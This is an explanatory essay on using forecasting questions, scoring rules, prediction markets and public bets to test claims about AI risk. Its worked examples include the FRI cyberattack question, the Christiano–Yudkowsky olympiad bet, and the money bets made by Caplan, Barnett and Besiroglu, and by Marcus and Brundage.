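# Forecasting questions, prediction markets and bets as tests of AI risk claims

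## How a claim about AI risk becomes a question that can be scored

Forecasting questions, prediction markets and bets let people attach a probability to a claim about the future and check it later. A forecasting question has a deadline and written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding the answer. The question "resolves" when somebody applies those rules. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Since about 2017, people who disagree about artificial intelligence have used all three to argue about existential catastrophe in particular, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

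Nobody can wait for an AI catastrophe and then check whose forecast was right. Some critics call the warnings unfalsifiable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable predictions about earlier ones. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts "P(doom)", a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, with the work of John Graunt. In 1662 he used London's parish records to show that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, a calculation that anyone with the same records could repeat. The usual proposed remedy is to write questions about AI that resolve within a few years and score people on their answers.

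### From a vague claim to a resolvable question

To turn a claim about AI risk into a question that can be scored, a writer has to specify an event, a threshold, a deadline, a source of evidence and a judge. The general meaning of "AI will make cyberattacks deadly" is clear, but two people could watch the same decade and disagree about whether it came true. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call a question at this stage a proto-question. Their software wrote 14,073 of them, added resolution criteria to each, and kept 1,499 after checks for quality and duplicates.

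The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, made a partial attempt at exactly this claim. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reported the results in 2024. One of their questions, with the tag "Cyberattacks", resolves yes if two conditions both hold:

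1. At least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 rely on the use of AI.
2. An external cybersecurity breach has caused the death or injury of at least 100 people before 2030.

The two conditions that define the event need not concern the same attack, and the second does not mention AI. If criminals without AI shut down a hospital network and harmed 100 patients, and AI helped with five of the period's ten costliest thefts, the answer would be yes even if no AI-assisted attack had injured anyone. The answer could still be no after an AI-run attack that killed 5,000 people, if only four of the ten costliest attacks relied on AI.

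The thresholds also have gaps. "Death or injury" means that 100 injuries and no deaths are enough for a yes. A hundred breaches that each kill one person would not count, because the wording calls for a single breach. "External" rules out sabotage by an employee. "Rely on" is the vaguest term, since it could cover an attack that an AI system planned and carried out or one in which a criminal used a chatbot to tidy up an email. FRI handled this better in a question on large AI-caused disasters, which counts an event only if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe that it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

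The deadline "before 2030" sets no start date. Read literally, it allows attacks from the 2010s to count among the ten, which leaves fewer places for attacks involving AI. A start date of 2023 would exclude those older attacks and make a yes easier to reach. Both readings are plausible, and a forecaster could reasonably give them quite different probabilities.

FRI didn't name a source or a judge for this question. The omission is forgivable because this was a "flash" question, meant to take participants about ten minutes, and FRI wrote fuller rules for the four questions it gave an hour each. But without an agreed ranking of attacks by cost, two honest judges could draw up different top-ten lists. One participant complained that another flash question had no judge, and called the resulting forecast "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast".

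A question that names its source still can't be scored if the source's data are unavailable. An expert checked 100 of the questions from Bosse and colleagues and found that three needed annulling for this reason, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. In the same paper, Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate at about 8% for Metaculus, a large forecasting site whose staff curate its questions.

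A stricter version of "Cyberattacks" might read: "Between 1 January 2024 and 31 December 2029, will a single cyberattack kill at least 100 people, according to an official inquiry, and will four of five named experts agree that the attackers could not have carried it out without an AI system?" This is closer to the original claim, but official inquiries take years, so an attack in late 2029 would probably count as a no. Like any wording, it also loses part of the claim, in this case the gradual spread of AI through ordinary cybercrime, which the first condition in FRI's version at least tried to capture.

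Loose wording can also make two people seem to disagree about what an event would mean when they have imagined different events. Rosenberg and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their study. Asked to imagine that a question resolves yes, someone who expects dangerous AI will picture a grave event, while someone who doesn't will picture one that only technically meets the wording.

### How a forecast earns a score

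FRI's participants fell into two groups, the "concerned" and the "skeptical", according to how likely they thought an AI-caused catastrophe was. On the "Cyberattacks" question, the median concerned participant gave a probability of 20% and the median skeptic gave 10%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. If the answer is yes, the concerned forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the skeptical forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If the answer is no, they score 0.04 and 0.01. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Gemini 3 Pro, the best AI model in the main test by Bosse and colleagues, averaged 0.134.

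The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. If the question resolves yes, the concerned forecast of 20% scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 and the skeptical forecast of 10% scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. If it resolves no, they score ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.9 = −0.11.

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most near certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast gains less than a hundredth of a point. If it doesn't, the logarithmic score drops from −4.6 to −6.9, while the Brier score only moves from 0.98 to just under 1. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 0% for something that then happens would score minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% or above 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The lower limit is awkward for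 AI risk because some forecasts fall close to it or below it. In FRI's study, the skeptics' median final forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and their lowest was 0.0001%.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. A rule that simply scored the probability given to the correct outcome would lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of landing on six. Under this simple rule, a forecast of 5% earns 0.80 on average and the honest forecast of 17% earns only 0.72, so forecasters gain by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecast scores higher, with an average of −0.45 against −0.54.

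A proper score on one question reveals very little about a forecaster's calibration, that is, whether events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The event either happens or doesn't, and both results are compatible with a 70% forecast. Suppose the true chance is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. On any single question, the better forecaster gets the worse score 30% of the time. Over ten such questions, six or fewer of the events happen about 35% of the time, which makes 60% look like the better estimate. Even over a hundred questions, the number of events that happen is closer to 60 than to 70 more than one time in ten.

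Those figures assume that the questions are independent. Questions about AI mostly aren't, because a year of fast progress affects many of their outcomes in the same direction. Twenty results may therefore provide only as much information as five independent ones. For a similar reason, Metaculus gives less weight to strongly correlated questions in its tournaments.

### Where people forecast, and what each setting rewards

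Metaculus rewards forecasters mainly with reputation. They enter probabilities and earn points, rankings and medals, and some tournaments also pay prize money. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. Both scores are averaged over the whole time the question is open, and any period without a forecast counts as zero. This rewards people who forecast early, cover many questions and keep their forecasts up to date.

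A proper scoring rule does not necessarily reward original thought. Metaculus's combined forecast beats most individuals, so a forecaster could get a decent score by copying it, and the site hides it at the start of many tournament questions. The points system that Metaculus replaced in late 2023 had a different weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that the system was proper but on many questions gave points even to a forecaster who was maximally wrong, so people who wanted points had reason to answer every question, whether or not they had thought about it.

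On Manifold, users trade with play money, and anyone can open a market on nearly anything. The questions vary widely and include unusual ones about AI that no exchange would list, but the person who opens a market usually also decides how it resolves. Traders gain by finding prices that are wrong, and they have no reason to trade when they agree with the price. They trade for reputation and fun, and some take it very seriously.

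Polymarket and Kalshi take real money, which gives people a stronger reason to look for mistakes and a reason to care about time. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that ranking people by profit discourages them from forecasting on long-term questions. Put numbers on that. Suppose a share that pays $1 on a yes to "Cyberattacks" costs 20 cents, with a little over three years to run, and a trader thinks that the true chance is 15%. She can buy the opposite share for 80 cents and expect 85 cents back. That is a gain of about 6% in all, or under 2% a year, and she may do better with a savings account unless the exchange pays interest on her stake. So an unlikely event with a distant deadline can stay overpriced even when informed traders know it. (Questions on extinction have a worse problem, since nobody would be around to collect.)

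A private bet needs only two people who disagree and can agree on terms. At even odds it reveals little, because the median concerned participant and the median skeptic would both bet "no" on "Cyberattacks", so there would be no bet. They could still bet at odds that fall between their two probabilities. If the concerned party stakes $15 against the skeptic's $85, each expects to gain $5. Such bets reward people for spotting an opponent's overconfidence and drafting the terms carefully.

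Organizers can pay a panel of experts to spend time on a question and explain their reasoning. FRI's participants each worked on the project for roughly 25 to 100 hours, wrote explanations and argued with the other side on video calls. A panel can take up questions that no market could settle for decades, including conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens. But it is harder to hold panelists accountable for their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that conditional forecasts lack the clear feedback of ordinary ones, and that there is little evidence on whether people make them well.

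### What a result can test

"Cyberattacks" should resolve in 2030. The result will settle the prediction itself, but it will provide little evidence of whether any participant is a skilled forecaster, which would take at least dozens of results to judge. How much it bears on the theory behind a prediction depends on how closely the two are connected. A person can expect deadly AI-assisted attacks because criminals adopt every useful tool, and have no view on whether advanced AI will escape human control, while someone else can be sure that it will escape and expect little harm from cybercrime before 2030.

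"Cyberattacks" is a proxy, a near-term, observable event that people use to learn about a later one that they cannot observe in time. Proxies are easy to come by, and many are no use in a given dispute. A crux is a question whose answer would be expected to change someone's probability of the outcome in dispute. The word "expected" matters here, because an alarming event that almost nobody thinks will happen makes a weak crux, however much it would change people's minds if it did.

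By that standard, the "Cyberattacks" question did badly. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 would be if the answer were yes, and if it were no. The concerned group's median was 21% in both cases. The skeptical group's median was 0.12% for a yes and 0.10% for a no.

An outsider could still learn something from the result. The likelihood ratio measures how much, by comparing the probabilities that the two views gave to that result. The median forecast of a yes was 20% in the concerned group and 10% in the skeptical group, so a yes would favour the concerned view by 2 to 1. A no would favour the skeptical view by only 0.9 to 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. (The logarithmic scores for a yes, −1.61 and −2.30, contain the same information, since they differ by the logarithm of 2.) A reader who began with equal trust in the two views would move to 67%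 for the concerned one after a yes, and to 47% after a no. Her probability of catastrophe would shift accordingly, even though neither group would have changed its own much.

That step is only as reliable as the link between each group's forecast about cyberattacks and its forecast about catastrophe. If the 20% came from a general sense of crime statistics, a yes would support that sense but provide almost no evidence about extinction. The forecasts are also rough, since each is the median of eleven people's answers after about ten minutes' thought. Finally, the calculation requires a probability for the near-term event under each view, stated in advance. Barnett and colleagues accuse the theorists of doom of failing to provide one.

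## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on the mathematics olympiad

Barnett and colleagues objected in 2025 that theories of doom make no early predictions. Paul Christiano had made much the same complaint to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021, and their argument led to a bet on whether, by 2025, an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students.

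Both men took AI risk seriously. Christiano had worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had been warning about AI for two decades. They disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected it to be gradual, with investment, capability and economic effects all growing visibly for years, while Yudkowsky expected life to go on more or less as usual until the world changed abruptly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who thought an AI revolution would be as gradual as the agricultural and industrial ones.

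### Looking for something to bet on

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky responded live to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two then argued about it. MIRI published the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that November. According to the essay, the main disagreement was about the period before superintelligent AI arrives, so in principle the two views should have led to different predictions about the near future. But much of the argument was about the past. In a later conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Christiano thought that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump it was.

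Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including whether measured trends would break, where AI profits would come from, how fast spending on AI would grow and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky replied that they would both extrapolate the same straight lines for the next few years, since he thought progress could stay smooth until shortly before the end. Christiano claimed that his beliefs about advanced AI also made him a better forecaster of ordinary AI progress, and he thought it was telling that Yudkowsky made no such claim about his own beliefs.

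Yudkowsky named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first two either. He was willing to bet on the third, but the bet was hard to settle because Yudkowsky could win only once the end of the world looked close enough to rule out four years of growth, when the winnings would be of little use to him. The two also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

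### The terms

The olympiad was one of the few subjects on which Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts differed. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each of the six problems is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten contests, while the other seven required five.

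The public IMO Grand Challenge had already set out rules for an AI attempt. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, though he rejected the challenge's condition that developers release the system as open source before the contest. Christiano at first thought this was out of reach by 2025, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, without having seen any new AI progress.

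Christiano set the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, prompted by an OpenAI post on solving formal mathematics problems. The bet would resolve yes if an AI built before the contest could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Christiano gave this 8%. He invited Yudkowsky to raise his own probability, and when Yudkowsky didn't, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. They staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

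Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests. By default this meant problem 6, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. This prediction was closer to his belief that the hardest problems, especially the ad hoc ones, were very hard for machines. Gold was a noisier target because an AI had four chances at it, and one of the four contests might contain many problems that suited machines.

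A commenter who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, another elite contest, thought the gap between the two probabilities should be wider. He pointed to the 2015 IMO, where a program built to solve standard problem types might have scored 35 points while being far from able to solve problem 6. Christiano found this plausible. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem, so it never became part of the bet.

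### What the result was worth

The two probabilities fix the likelihood ratio. A yes was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's number as on Christiano's (0.16 against 0.08). A no was slightly more probable on Christiano's (0.92 against 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1). Christiano expressed these ratios in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2:

- Yes: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky.
- No: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit to Christiano.

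Christiano would therefore have needed to win about eight bets like this to make up for losing one. That is fair, since he was claiming that he would usually win, but it also means that neither man could expect to learn much from the bet. By their own forecasts, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was 0.04 bits.

Christiano at first said the bit meant that an onlooker who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a yes. A commenter called this "far too strong", because neither man had spent much effort on the question. The commenter would shift the weights by a factor of about 1.05 after a yes and 1.005 after a no, and by more if the yes came in 2022 than if it came in 2025. A factor of 1.05 would move the onlooker from 50% to about 51% for Yudkowsky, rather than to 67%.

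Christiano largely conceded. His figures followed from a standard rule for weighting experts by how well they predict, but he saw two reasons to update less. First, onlookers already had other evidence about both men, which wasn't independent of this result. Second, the bet compared a few hours' thinking by each man, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the advice on weights into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

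A further reason for caution is that a yes would favour anyone who was optimistic about AI and mathematics, whatever they thought about takeoff. One commenter in the thread took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for reasons he thought were different from Yudkowsky's, and guessed that most people in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, and said he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position. Another participant had just bet a new Manifold market on the question down from 58% to 40%. If the answer was yes, even a 40% forecast would score 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky's 16%.

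### The updates Christiano announced

Christiano also wrote down how his views would change if an AI won gold by the deadline. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard" (abrupt) takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow, smooth scaling of machine learning does. He would also take it as general evidence that he was too confident in his picture of the future.

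If he gives gold an 8% chance, and a yes would raise his probability of transformative AI from 25% to 40%, then to be consistent he must lower it to about 23.7% after a no, since 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 = 25. By the same calculation, his probability of a hard takeoff would fall from 30% to about 28%. Before the result, the expected size of his shift on transformative AI was therefore only about 2.4 percentage points, even though a yes would have moved him by 15. He announced no update for the probability of catastrophe.

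Christiano listed the questions that a yes would not settle, and they cover most of the original dispute. He called the bet a "brute test" of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It would provide little evidence about deep facts concerning intelligence, since he thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test the habit of extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also couldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields or whether heavy investment comes before a takeoff, because theorem proving had attracted little money and had little economic impact. He knew of many questions that did bear on these issues, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one on which they disagreed.

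He added that he would not update on a bronze or silver medal, which he guessed had a 20% chance. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less.

### The argument over the rules

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, a silver-medal level. The systems took up to several days. Neither the medal nor the time met the terms of the bet, but the result led traders to take the possibility of a gold in 2025 seriously, and small differences in wording began to matter.

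Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, which tilted it towards yes. Two traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems after the event, provided that it had never seen them. Christiano settled this by saying that he would now judge only on the 2025 contest. When a trader asked why the sweepstakes version of the market had closed, another user replied that the resolution criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes market.

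The larger problem was that the two had different deadlines in mind. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's terms required a system built before the July contest. Christiano said he would have given about a 10% chance to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December. He wouldn't call it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory based on a late attempt, but the two would have been predicting different events.

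Before the contest he posted a page of further rules on Manifold. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but only complete solutions would count. Developers had to choose the system in advance, and they couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, but the market price had fallen to 45% from above 80% some months earlier.

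On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems on that year's IMO, scoring 35 out of 42. This was the minimum score for gold. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists, recruited outside the official contest process, graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Two days later, Google DeepMind reported the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. The IMO's own graders marked that model's solutions, and the IMO's president confirmed the result.

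The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and human contestants. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports his point that a team's results could improve enormously if its leader gave the students more time, let them work together, submitted only their best solution or quietly withdrew them after a failure. His warning matters less for the bet than for judging how capable the systems were, because Christiano's rules let a system generate many candidate proofs as long as it picked one itself within the time limit.

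The Manifold price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved yes. According to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano confirmed the result. Prices also depended on who judged the result. In another market on an AI gold in 2025, the last listed trades priced a "no" share at 99.9 cents. That market's rules, reproduced in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, relied on two prize bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, to declare a winner.

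Yudkowsky had told traders that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. No such account has turned up, nor has any statement from either man on whether Christiano made the updates he had announced. Christiano's condition for a smaller update was met, since the gold came in one year out of four and problem 6 went unsolved. The original figures were also out of date by then. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that many people already put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%.

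### How much the gold medal showed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was poor evidence of new mathematical ability. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems that the AI systems solved between 5 and 25, and problem 6 a "brutal" 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest therefore had no problem in the range where a new ability would have shown. Epoch AI credits the models with a gain in reliability, however, because they submitted one proof per problem and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

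This is convincing about the models' limits, but less convincing as a claim that nothing surprising happened. Before the contest, Greg Burnham, who wrote the article, published a forecast giving only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or produce a qualitatively creative solution. Both companies' models solved problem 3. He could fairly reply that this problem 3 was unusually easy, since more than 15% of the human contestants solved it, but nobody knew that when he made the forecast. He also admitted that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

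Christiano had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, ad hoc combinatorics. The result was consistent with that belief, since Problem 6 was hard combinatorics and neither model solved it. He lost on the medal because the set of problems was lopsided enough for the models to reach gold without Problem 6. He was also wrong about which kind of system would reach gold, as he had been more worried about a specialized theorem prover doing so in a year with a low threshold.

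The result is even weaker evidence of an abrupt takeoff. A gradualist could cite Google DeepMind's move from four solved problems in 2024 to five in 2025, although the company also replaced a specialized system that needed days with a general one that needed hours. Forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress. In one series, the median forecast for the first AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. But someone can underestimate the speed of progress in mathematics without being wrong about whether AI will advance gradually or in a sudden jump.

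## Money bets with skeptics about what AI would not be able to do

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their reputations, and both already took AI risk seriously. Between 2022 and 2024, other people bet money on whether AI would reach a specified level of ability by a fixed date. Two of the bets went badly for the skeptics within two years, and a third runs until the end of 2027.

### Caplan's economics exams

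The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labor economics, and it earned a D. He doubted that it would improve quickly. In *AI Bet!*, he explained that he thought at least 95% of new technologies fell far short of what was promised, and he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. Matthew Barnett, then studying AI trends at Epoch AI, bet against him in January 2023.

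Caplan and Barnett bet $500 each, and Barnett paid in advance. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chose. The AI would get one attempt at each, and Caplan would grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett would win if it earned an A or A− on at least five of the six. Since Caplan wrote and graded the exams, Barnett could appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who could replace a flawed or unfairly graded exam with an older one.

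OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the same midterm. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A, and that only three students had done better. It got full marks on two questions about what particular economists had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics, which required basic supply and demand. Barnett graded the exam himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, but he thought the margin was too small to be sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

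Caplan had wondered whether his blog post about the exam was in the training data. In April he gave GPT-4 a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. According to Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, the model scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and he called it "the real deal".

Caplan's forecast failed within about three months, almost six years before the bet's deadline. He didn't concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement since.

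Caplan was clear about what he had got wrong. He said he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him and that this software was the exception to his rule about overhyped technology. When he announced the bet, a commenter had warned him about that rule, saying that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint can be right 95% of the time and still miss every technology that transforms the world. Another commenter doubted that the exams meant much, since doing well in school has little overlap with doing a job.

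### Seven milestones and two concessions

Nine months before he bet against Caplan, Barnett had bet on slow progress. In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) They bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3-to-1 odds in their favour.

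Barnett later went through the list and criticized almost every item.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Guessing alone gives 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run with more than 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Would happen easily if computing power kept doubling every six months |
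| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, counting one answer per problem | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Still a sound prediction |
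| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Self-driving was already quite good, and most people drive much further in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Helm-Burger therefore needed to be more than 75% confident of winning to expect a profit. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning it to break even.

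This made the offer an odd reply to the post. One commenter pointed out that a person could consistently give dangerous AI a 30% chance and refuse a bet that required 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them much more likely than AGI. His argument holds for the exam-like milestones but not for the robot or the car. The post's author replied that an AI could become dangerous through extraordinary skill at writing software while understanding the physical world little better than AI did in 2022.

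Later in 2022, a Google model did far better than its predecessors on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many required only routine calculation. He noticed that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so it was a poor guide to what larger models could do. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded on 16 March 2023, although he thought he had not strictly lost yet, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. One of the winners confirmed that both had paid.

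Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu conceded early, so nobody had to rule on each milestone. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% on each of 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had met that standard. An AI did reach the olympiad gold standard in July 2025, on the terms the bet had borrowed. Traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave the pair only an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version, which implies a 92% chance that at least two milestones would be met. The dishwashing robot probably remains out of reach, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

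Barnett at first said that his main lesson from the MATH result was that the problems were easy, and that his median date for AGI had moved by only a few years. By the time he conceded, his forecasts had moved more. Over two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the single most likely year for such a transformation was around 2034, but his median was later because regulation, war or other setbacks might cause long delays. He announced no change in his probability of catastrophe.

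### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, has a bet that is still open. His opponent is Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

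1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
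5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, again with little or no help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, again with little or no help.
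10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. (A later clarification suggests 20 papers from different fields, with all 20 converted correctly.)

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Brundage therefore needs to be about 91% confident that AI will complete eight tasks for the bet to favour him, while Marcus only has to think the chance is lower than that. The two added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result will affect only which charities get the money.

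Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require work of prize-winning quality, so he can't win without at least one of those. Both men agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but seven would be strong evidence too, and Marcus would win the bet. One commenter argued that tasks 7, 8 and 9 demand much more than AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. The 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

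The judges, whom the bettors choose together, have wide discretion. They can count a task that no AI has attempted if it looks feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They don't have to rule until after 2027, and no count for late 2026 by them or either bettor has been found. The latest tally is Marcus's own for 2025, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, where he wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". That range shows how much the count depends on how strictly someone reads words like "reliably".

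The coding task, task 6, is a good example. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing very large software projects when a computer can easily check the work. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on projects of this kind that would take a person years or even decades. For a 90% success rate, the projects would be more like hours or days long. An AI system could therefore soon pass task 6 if the judge only wanted impressive code, but might not if the judge insisted on reliably bug-free code.

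The video game task is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models which repeatedly played a complex board game showed little sign of learning from experience. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that one set of agents playing the card-based video game Slay the Spire succeeded in six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and in none of 21 runs two levels up. This result is weak evidence about whether AI can master the basics of "almost any new video game", because that requires less than playing well. But the agents had software designed for the game, which made the test easier than the one in the bet.

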